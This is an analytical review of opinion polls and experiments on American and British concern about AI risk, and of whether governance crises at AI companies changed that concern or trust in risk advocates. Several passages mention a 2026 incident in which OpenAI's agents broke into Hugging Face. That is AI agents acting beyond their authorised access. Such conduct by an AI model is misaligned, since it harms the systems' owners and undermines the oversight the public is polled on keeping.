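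In the same two polls, the share of people who were not at all concerned about AI ending humanity changed more clearly, rising from 17 to 23 percent. Even with a design effect of 2, the standard error of that change is only 1.4 points. Picking out the answer that moved most after seeing the results somewhat overstates the evidence, but a six-point rise is still hard to explain by chance. Some Americans probably became more dismissive of the danger between April and November.

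The fall from 43 percent to 36 percent over the following year is also too large for sampling error to explain well. The standard error of the change is about 2.6 points with a design effect of 2.

### Why one weekend cannot explain seven months

The two polls were 231 days apart, and Altman's firing came three days before the second. A steady decline of 0.4 points a month would have produced the same three-point fall as a sudden drop after the firing. Concern may also have been unusually high in the first poll because the pause letter was still in the news. It could then have fallen as people forgot the letter, regardless of what OpenAI's board did.

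Between the two polls, Altman, Amodei and others signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at the start of November, and people had seven more months to get used to ChatGPT. Some of these events might have raised concern and others lowered it, and the polls measure only the net result.

YouGov also ran the November poll midway through the crisis. Nobody who answered on 20 November knew that the directors would lose, so the poll could not measure any damage their defeat did to risk advocates. By the next reading, a year later, Leike had resigned with a warning and reporters had revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. One might expect those events to make people more worried, but concern fell, so if they had that effect, something else outweighed it.

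In the spring of 2025, the figures moved without a governance crisis. Concern about extinction rose by six points between March and June. The share of YouGov respondents who thought AI's overall effect on society would be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. A change after a crisis would have to be larger or faster than these to stand out, and the three-point fall in 2023 was not.

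### What other repeated polls found

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew's latest results are in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
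| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Pew ran its 2023 survey in the summer, before OpenAI's board fired Altman, so the firing did not cause that year's 14-point jump. The next survey ran on 12–18 August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The failed intervention of November 2023 and the departures of May 2024 both happened between the two surveys, and the figure for all adults moved by one point. Pew's 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. Two polls of that size could detect a change of about two and a half points.

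Pew's surveys are good evidence on whether the crises had a lasting effect on general concern, and they suggest there was none. They cannot rule out a brief effect, because nine months passed between the firing and the next survey. The latest survey, on 22–28 June 2026, was too early to capture any of that summer's events.

The steady total after 2023 also combines two opposite trends. Concern about AI in daily life rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and over. By spring 2026, the figures were 43 percent for the younger group and 44 percent for the older one. Each group had only a few hundred people, but the changes are large. Young adults had become warier of AI in daily life but, it seems, less worried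 about extinction, so neither concern is a reliable measure of the other in that age group.

Other polls repeated their questions after longer gaps. In December 2025, 63 percent of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. Two readings that far apart cannot show whether worry dipped in 2024, as it did in YouGov's polls. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, on the 2026 results of a survey with Bentley University, reports that attitudes had been improving until they lost momentum. That fits YouGov's dip and recovery, and it does not suggest that the events at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 started a lasting rise in alarm.

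Quinnipiac University polled Americans before and after at least some of the crises of summer 2026, asking whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55 percent expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). By the end of September the figure was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called "little changed". The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation both came between the two polls, and neither seems to have made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives.

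Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos found a small rise over a shorter period. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the pollsters first asked the question in March, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). A three-point rise is weak evidence that opinion changed. Each poll would need about 2,000 respondents for that rise to be statistically significant under simple random sampling, and over 3,000 with a design effect like YouGov's.

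In October 2026, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent of Americans held that view in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC research institute. The figure is high, but a single poll cannot show whether it had risen since the spring.

YouGov also has a longer-running British poll on which threats are most likely to wipe out humanity. After six years of tracking, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden rise in the share naming AI, and connected it with ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported another increase in worry. The 2023 rise is more interesting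 because it followed a public statement by experts and executives, so people may respond to a warning even without upheaval inside a company.

People can become much more concerned about AI without making it a political priority. Shortly before the crises of summer 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters. Although 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A crisis therefore had much more room to make AI matter more to voters than to introduce them to the idea that it is dangerous.

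### How a poll could isolate the effect of a crisis

The best opportunity would be a survey already under way when the news broke. Suppose a pollster had interviewed people from 13 to 21 November 2023. Altman's firing on the 17th would have split the respondents into those who answered before it and those who answered after. Since nobody chose when to answer based on news that had not yet happened, the two groups should be alike except for what the later one had heard. The difference between their answers would estimate the immediate effect of the crisis. Political scientists call this an "unexpected event during survey" design.

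Comparing people interviewed before and after a crisis rests on two assumptions. The first is that early and late respondents are the same kind of people. Often they are not, because pollsters reach some people, such as retirees, sooner than busier people. Researchers can compare the two groups' age, party and education, and adjust for any differences. The second assumption is that nothing else relevant happened at the same time. Researchers can check both assumptions by looking for an effect where there should be none, either by splitting the earlier interviews at an arbitrary date or by testing a question that the crisis should not have influenced.

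The design also needs more people than most polls have. With 1,000 interviews on each side of the event and a design effect of 1.65, the smallest significant change in a figure near 45 percent would be between five and six points. A poll as large as YouGov's first, in April 2023, could detect a change of less than two points if it were split in half around the event. But that poll took place months before the firing, and YouGov's smaller November poll started after it.

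The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has come closest to a suitable design, though its surveys date from 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of randomly selected adults who answered the same questions twice, first between 17 February and 20 March and then between 16 June and 19 July. Of the 1,330 people in the first round, 1,241 took part again. Interviewing the same people removes much of the chance variation between samples. For the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, this reduced the uncertainty around the change from ±4.8 points to ±3.7.

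That share went from 42 to 39 percent (39.5 before rounding), and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent. Neither change was significant. Opposition to new data centers near respondents' homes rose significantly, from 49 to 61 percent. So the survey could detect a change in opinion about AI, and four months was long enough for one to happen.

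The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot show the effect of that event. It is an excellent baseline if the center questions the same people again. The center had also split the June and July interviews into two separate samples, from 16 to 28 June and from 7 to 19 July. If a crisis had broken out in the week between them, researchers could have compared the two, but with about 660 people in each, they would have needed a difference of about seven points to be confident of an effect.

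An alternative that does not depend on lucky timing is an *interrupted time series*. Researchers take many regular readings before the event to establish a trend, project it forward, and check whether later readings depart from it. YouGov's series is too sparse for this around November 2023, because its only two earlier readings came from the same fortnight in April and cannot show a trend. The Reuters/Ipsos question is better suited to the events of 2026, because Ipsos repeated it within a month, but Ipsos first asked it only in March of that year.

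None of the polls discussed here used either design to study Altman's firing, so they can't show whether that weekend briefly raised or lowered concern. A large, lasting effect is unlikely, though, because general concern in Pew's surveys was almost the same before and after.

### New models and job fears

AI itself is the clearest rival explanation for changes in concern. The largest rise in Pew's series came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, and the jump in Britain came in the same year. Using AI tools may also matter. In April 2023, 63 percent of Americans who used them somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. As more people started using the tools, concern could have risen even if governance crises had no effect. But the comparison does not prove that use causes worry, because young people used AI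 more and, at the time, also worried more about extinction in general.

Fear for jobs is another possible explanation, and it fits some series better than others. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a steeper rise, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Over the same eleven months, more people also came to expect AI to harm them in their daily lives, and the two increases are probably connected.

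Job fears explain much less of the 2025 recovery in concern about extinction. In August 2024, 48 percent of American workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. By June 2025 only 31 percent did, so this fear fell while the fear of extinction grew. The share of workers worried about losing their own job or having their hours reduced stayed at about 35 percent.

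These other causes also complicate any claim about the summer of 2026. New models, news of the break-in and talk of job losses reached people at the same time, and a rise in the figure for a general question like the Reuters/Ipsos one could reflect any of them.

### When liberals and conservatives moved apart

In 2023, YouGov found slightly less concern about AI ending humanity among liberals (42 percent) than among conservatives (45 percent). By September 2026, concern had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, their 19-point rise would be far outside sampling error.

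Polls from the years between help to date the change, though they divide people by party instead of ideology. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI was chosen by 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats. This gap may reflect views on climate change more than views on AI, since 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change and only 12 percent of Republicans did, which left Democrats with fewer choices for anything else. Still, the poll gives no evidence that AI had become a Democratic cause.

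When YouGov asked its usual question in the spring of 2026, 52 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of independents said they were concerned. With 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans in the sample, the four-point gap between the parties had a margin of error of about ten points, so the true gap could easily have been zero. The Annenberg survey found a similarly small gap in June and July, when 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative.

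By 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to a poll for *The Economist* reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The question differs from the earlier ones, and liberals are a narrower group than Democrats, so the size of the change is uncertain. Even so, most of the gap between the parties probably opened between the spring and September of 2026, perhaps within a few weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

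The break-in may not have been the cause. Candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections, and voters may have taken cues from elites on their own side, as Zaller's theory predicts. Liberals and conservatives may also have drawn different lessons from the same news without prompting from politicians.

The gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives were about as worried in September 2026 as they had been in 2023. If the crises had discredited risk advocates among conservatives, that group's concern might have fallen, but there is no sign that it did. There is also no sign that the Hugging Face break-in persuaded conservatives to worry more.

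In the Annenberg survey, the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53 percent in the winter to 58 percent in the summer, so they were not simply becoming more comfortable with it. Opposition to nearby data centers rose over the same months by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Voters in both parties had turned against the industry on this local, tangible question just before they divided over how serious its risks were.

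## Polls that ask people about the crisis itself

When no earlier poll exists for comparison, pollsters can ask people directly whether a crisis changed their minds, or survey them just after it. Pollsters ran both kinds of poll after several of the governance crises since 2023. These polls show how people react to a brief account of a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence that the crisis changed public opinion. Very few include questions about the people who gave the warning.

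### How Americans answered risk advocates before the crises

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with close ties to effective altruism, polled American adults online about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The poll ran on 2 and 3 June 2023, five months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. After adjusting the answers of 2,407 people to match the adult population, the group estimated that 59 percent of adults agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed.

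The same people seemed much calmer on other questions. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26 percent, but half gave about 15 percent or less, and the most common answer was around 1 percent. About 68 percent worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all. That level of worry had hardly changed since Rethink Priorities' previous survey in April, before the statement came out. A random adult in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a random adult in April, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

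So most Americans would already endorse the advocates' main claim if asked, even without worrying about it much. A similar majority after a crisis does not show that the crisis persuaded anyone.

### Two polls about the turmoil at OpenAI

The best-known polls about the crisis come from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. It questioned 1,238 registered voters online on 29 and 30 November 2023, a week after Altman's return. According to AIPI's *New Poll*, 59 percent thought the "leadership chaos at OpenAI" increased the need for government regulation of AI, and 13 percent thought it reduced the need.

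This result fits the argument that a failed intervention can strengthen the case for outside rules. Daniel Colson, who runs AIPI, said the affair showed that private industry could not govern AI. But the result does not show what voters thought of the directors, since a voter could want regulation either because they thought the board was right about Altman or because they thought it was incompetent.

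AIPI ran another poll on 18 May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left. It showed 1,089 registered voters videos of OpenAI's new model, GPT-4o. It also told them that safety researchers had left, that OpenAI had disbanded their team, and that Leike had complained that the team lacked resources while the company put new products first. In AIPI's *Poll*, 47 percent said this made them view OpenAI less favourably, 9 percent said more favourably, and 44 percent said it made no difference. Again, 59 percent thought the events strengthened the case for regulation.

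Republicans (61 percent) and independents (64 percent) were both above that average, so Democrats must have been below it. After watching the GPT-4o videos, 62 percent of Republicans were worried, compared with 50 percent of Democrats. Democrats later became the more worried party.

The May poll is less precise than its sample size suggests. AIPI reported a margin of error of 5.2 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 355 people. The 3-point difference between 47 and 44 percent therefore means little, but both figures are far above 9 percent.

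### Why people report changes of mind that did not happen

Both AIPI polls asked people how their opinions had changed. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Alexander Coppock tested such questions in *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) and found that they measure change badly. People often report what they think now, and the pollster counts it as a change. A voter who has wanted AI regulation for years will probably say that the chaos at OpenAI increases the need for it, because no other answer expresses that opinion.

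Some theories of trust predict different reactions to the firing of Altman, a failed intervention, and the departures of May 2024, an insider break. Yet in AIPI's polls, 59 percent of voters drew the same conclusion both times. The two events may have been equally persuasive, but a simpler explanation is that about six in ten voters favoured regulation anyway. The figures for OpenAI's reputation follow the same pattern. In the May poll, 52 percent had an unfavourable opinion of the company, close to the 47 percent who said their opinion had got worse.

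Graham and Coppock proposed asking people what they would think if they had never learned of the event, then comparing that with what they think now. In their experiments, this method greatly reduced the error. A pollster would ask people to rate OpenAI now, and then ask how they would have rated it if they hadn't heard about Leike. The method still relies on people's guesses about themselves, but it lets someone who always disliked OpenAI say so without claiming that their opinion changed.

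AIPI also gave voters the story before asking for their reaction. Someone who had never heard of Leike learned about him during the interview and moments later reported what effect he had had. The result describes a public in which everyone has just read the same short summary, unlike the real public of May 2024. AIPI compared OpenAI with Microsoft, which 54 percent of voters viewed favourably, and Google, at 61 percent, but gave voters bad news only about OpenAI.

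The November 2023 poll shows most clearly how a description affects answers. AIPI described effective accelerationists as people who want to do everything possible to speed up AI and who think the benefits outweigh the risks. 13 percent of voters viewed them favourably and 65 percent unfavourably. Few voters can have known of the group before the interview, so they were mostly judging AIPI's description. A hostile description of effective altruists could probably have produced a similar result.

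### Campaigning sponsors and easy agreement

AIPI openly says its core mission is to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the ...". A sponsor with that aim can report its numbers honestly and still influence the outcome by choosing what to ask. In November 2023, when journalists were blaming effective altruism for the firing, AIPI published voters' opinion of effective accelerationists, who oppose AIPI's position, but published no matching figure for effective altruists.

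But pollsters with no such campaign also find high support for regulation. At the end of September 2026, 86 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same survey, 81 percent thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported. AIPI's sponsorship therefore does not explain why so many voters favour regulation. Whether events at OpenAI affected that support remains doubtful.

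People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, includes several agree-or-disagree statements. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Eighty-four percent agreed with a single statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. A voter who doubted the danger but wanted Congress to look into it had to accept or reject both claims.

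Support was lower when AIPI gave the arguments for and against a policy. Government safety testing of AI models got 59 percent, a formal safety review 65 percent, and shared international standards 55 percent. Some of the gap must come from differences between the policies, because an off switch is easier to like than an international agreement. Rethink Priorities also checked in 2023 whether the word "agree" made a difference. It asked everyone, in random order, whether they agreed with the extinction statement and whether they supported it. The results were almost the same, with 59 percent agreeing and 58 percent supporting it. Neither question included an argument against the statement, so the check tested only the choice of verb.

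### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

YouGov asked a better question in a March 2026 poll for *The Economist*. It asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, or whether the military should be able to use them however it wants. Forty-four percent sided with the companies and 25 percent with the military. YouGov asked for people's current opinions, offered both positions, and had no campaign to promote.

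Democrats favoured the companies' right to set limits by 64 to 10 percent, while Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24 percent. That same spring, Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned that AI might end humanity. Zaller's theory of elite cues predicts this kind of split, because the dispute set Anthropic against a Republican administration. Republicans may also just trust the armed forces more.

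People who expected AI to have mostly negative effects on society sided with the companies over the military, 52 to 18 percent. Those who expected mostly positive effects were divided, 40 to 45 percent. Many people who distrust AI therefore accepted an AI company as a check on the government, but someone could support that principle without trusting Anthropic.

### The polls that followed Coxon's resignation

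Several pollsters conducted surveys in the two weeks after Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a report by the Anadolu news agency, covers the same poll, so it does not independently confirm Politico's figures.

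Seventeen percent of those adults thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant, and 26 percent called it moderate, for a total of 63 percent. The total was 70 percent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent among those who voted for Donald Trump.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, linked these results to Coxon's post and to Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. The "now" in the title implies a change, but Public First had no earlier results to compare with. Amodei's essay came out the day before interviewing began, and Altman and Musk endorsed it, so even a proven rise in concern that week could not have been attributed to Coxon alone.

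*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Politico's results seem to conflict with this, since 48 percent chose a pause and 31 percent chose to continue. The difference may come from the answer options, because support for a halt varies greatly with the alternative offered.

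| Poll | Options | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | A temporary ban on building more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | The same ban, or regulatory guardrails | 21% |
| Politico's poll, as reported by The Express Tribune, September 2026 | A pause, or continued development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including a slowdown | 30% |

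AIPI asked the same voters both questions in the same interview, so a change in opinion cannot explain the fall from 63 to 21 percent. Most of the voters wanted some restriction and chose the milder one when it was offered. A newspaper could have used one question to report that the public wants to ban more powerful AI, and the other to report that it rejects a ban. Quinnipiac's survey included a slowdown as one of the options, and 47 percent chose it.

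Quinnipiac also found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, 52 percent were still more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while only 33 percent were more concerned about the danger that risk advocates talk about most, autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

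Two of these autumn polls came out around 1 October, when OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public, but neither can show how people reacted because both surveyed them before then. Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September. AP-NORC did its survey in September, and Labow (2026) presented the findings on 8 October in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

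### How many people had heard of the crises

An event can change the opinions only of people who hear about it. AIPI's reports on its two OpenAI polls do not give the share of voters who already knew about the firing or the departures, and the reports on Politico's poll do not give the share who knew about Coxon's resignation. Polls on how well known the companies and their leaders are offer a rough guide to how many people knew.

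Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 people, found that 31 percent of American adults were not familiar with Altman in April 2026, two and a half years after his firing. Another 24 percent knew of him but had no favourable or unfavourable opinion. YouGov's *Sam Altman* puts the share of people who have heard of him lower, at 57 percent. Some people may remember that the boss of the ChatGPT company lost his job without remembering his name, so more people could be aware of the firing than these figures suggest. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that nearly everyone followed the story.

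The companies' products are better known than the companies. Caltech found that 74 percent of a sample of registered voters had heard of OpenAI, compared with at least 92 percent for each of the older technology giants. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51 percent had heard of Anthropic's Claude. That survey took place after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and less than three months before Coxon resigned. About half of adults would therefore have needed to be told what Anthropic makes before news of a researcher leaving the company could mean much to them.

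Even these numbers may be too high, because people claim to know things they do not. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 people, 22 percent said they were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* compares this with an earlier survey of 6,130 people, in which 19 percent claimed to have heard of the movement. After checks on whether they really had, the estimate fell to 2.6 percent, which may still be somewhat too high. A question such as "Have you heard about the resignation at Anthropic?" would need similar checks.

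### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent said they had no trust at all in them, 29 percent said not much, 21 percent said some, and 3 percent said a lot. Only 27 percent of adults trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, according to a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

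A comparison of executives suggests that the governance crises are not to blame for this distrust. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, described a CNBC poll that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Sixty-nine percent did not trust Altman, compared with 70 percent for Elon Musk and 71 percent for Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir did worst, at 81 percent. Nadella did best, but only 35 percent trusted him.

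Altman had been at the centre of most of the crises, but his ratings were no worse than Musk's or Zuckerberg's. Young Americans seem to distrust powerful technology executives as a group, and the crises may have contributed to that distrust.

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. American politicians have not gained from the industry's poor reputation. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and the Associated Press reported that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

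Polls about company leaders are a poor guide to the credibility of risk advocates because the two groups overlap. On 13 November 2026 YouGov asked Americans about the trustworthiness of "the leaders of major AI companies" (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). That phrase covers Altman and Amodei, who signed the statement on extinction, as well as executives who think such fears are exaggerated. A respondent could give a low rating because they think the leaders are reckless or because they think the leaders are scaremongers. The words "in general" also combine honesty and competence, which a crisis can affect differently.

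### Trust in the people who warn

Of these polls, Politico's comes closest to measuring whether the public believes people who warn about AI risk. About half of the adults surveyed thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Twenty-six percent thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

This finding and Quinnipiac's on trust came from separate surveys in the same month. If both are accurate for adults as a whole, at least about a quarter distrust the leaders of AI companies and still think the leaders' warnings are sincere, because half and 74 percent add up to about 124 percent. Politico's question covers only sincerity, so someone who thinks Amodei is sincere may still think he is wrong. The question also leaves out the academics, the nonprofits and the employees who resigned.

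A few other surveys ask about broader groups that include some risk advocates. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov's panel in November and December 2025. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. This result is easier to believe because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own industry. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has the opposite interest but found a similar order. Its respondents most often wanted international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how advanced AI develops, with technology companies in fourth place.

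Many people would count Hinton and Bengio as independent experts, but they would also count scientists who think extinction is a distraction from more immediate harms. A scientific reputation also carries more weight with some people than with others. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI itself was not a polarized issue among American adults, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

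Polls show only indirect support for employees who speak out. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 69 percent of likely voters backed a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks, and 14 percent opposed it. Support was almost identical among Democrats (68 percent) and Republicans (70 percent). AIPI had told voters that supporters say such employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems, and that opponents warn about leaks of company secrets. Voters could want to protect employees like Leike or Korbak without believing what any particular one of them said.

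None of these polls asked people to rate a named risk advocate outside the AI companies before and after a crisis, so none can show whether a crisis changed public trust in such a person. Pollsters would also struggle to find enough people who know of effective altruism. If 2.6 percent of adults have really heard of the movement, a national sample of 2,000 would include about 52 of them. Even with simple random sampling, their answers would have a margin of error of nearly 14 points. Most other respondents would have no opinion of the movement that a crisis could change.

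## Experiments on who is believed about risk

Researchers can directly test what polls only suggest by randomly assigning people to read different warnings, or the same warning from different speakers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers is probably due to what they read. Most experiments on AI vary the message. Much of what psychologists know about the speaker's effect comes from older work on other subjects, such as crime, health care and climate change.

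### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics of risk advocates often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all sound alike.

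The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
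| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

People who read headlines about extinction rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing it on the five-point scale. In Study 1, the same headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3.

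The complaint about distraction is therefore probably wrong about ordinary readers, though it could still be right about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi did not vary who was speaking, so their readers could have taken the danger more seriously while thinking no better of the people who warn about it.

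### Warnings that persuade and warnings that motivate

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing AI in human terms made little difference to what 718 readers thought of it. A further 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that the data were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed opinions about humans losing control of AI, the possibility risk advocates most want people to consider.

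These figures compare the same readers before and after the reading, without a control group. The result on safety testing is also less reliable because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that subject before and after, which may explain some of the change.

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth of the six themes.

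The result suited Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigns to focus on everyday harms. Their method also ranks messages only against one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still persuade many people. But the ranking fits polls that found many more Americans think extinction is likely than treat AI as a political priority.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people attended and that 89 could be matched across the two surveys.

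They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, so a few changed answers could move it by a whole range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

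The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

The survey had no control group, so it can't show how the same people would have answered after hearing an equally able opponent of Soares. The audience was self-selected, and 93 percent already agreed before the talk that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to give a higher number afterwards, even anonymously. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. At most, the survey suggests that an advocate can slightly shift a sympathetic audience's views in one evening.

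### Scientists, journalists and executives

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's effect on the environment, either favourable or unfavourable, and attributed it at random to a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the unfavourable text lowered people's expectations by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. Across both speakers, it raised support for stricter regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The speaker made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges.

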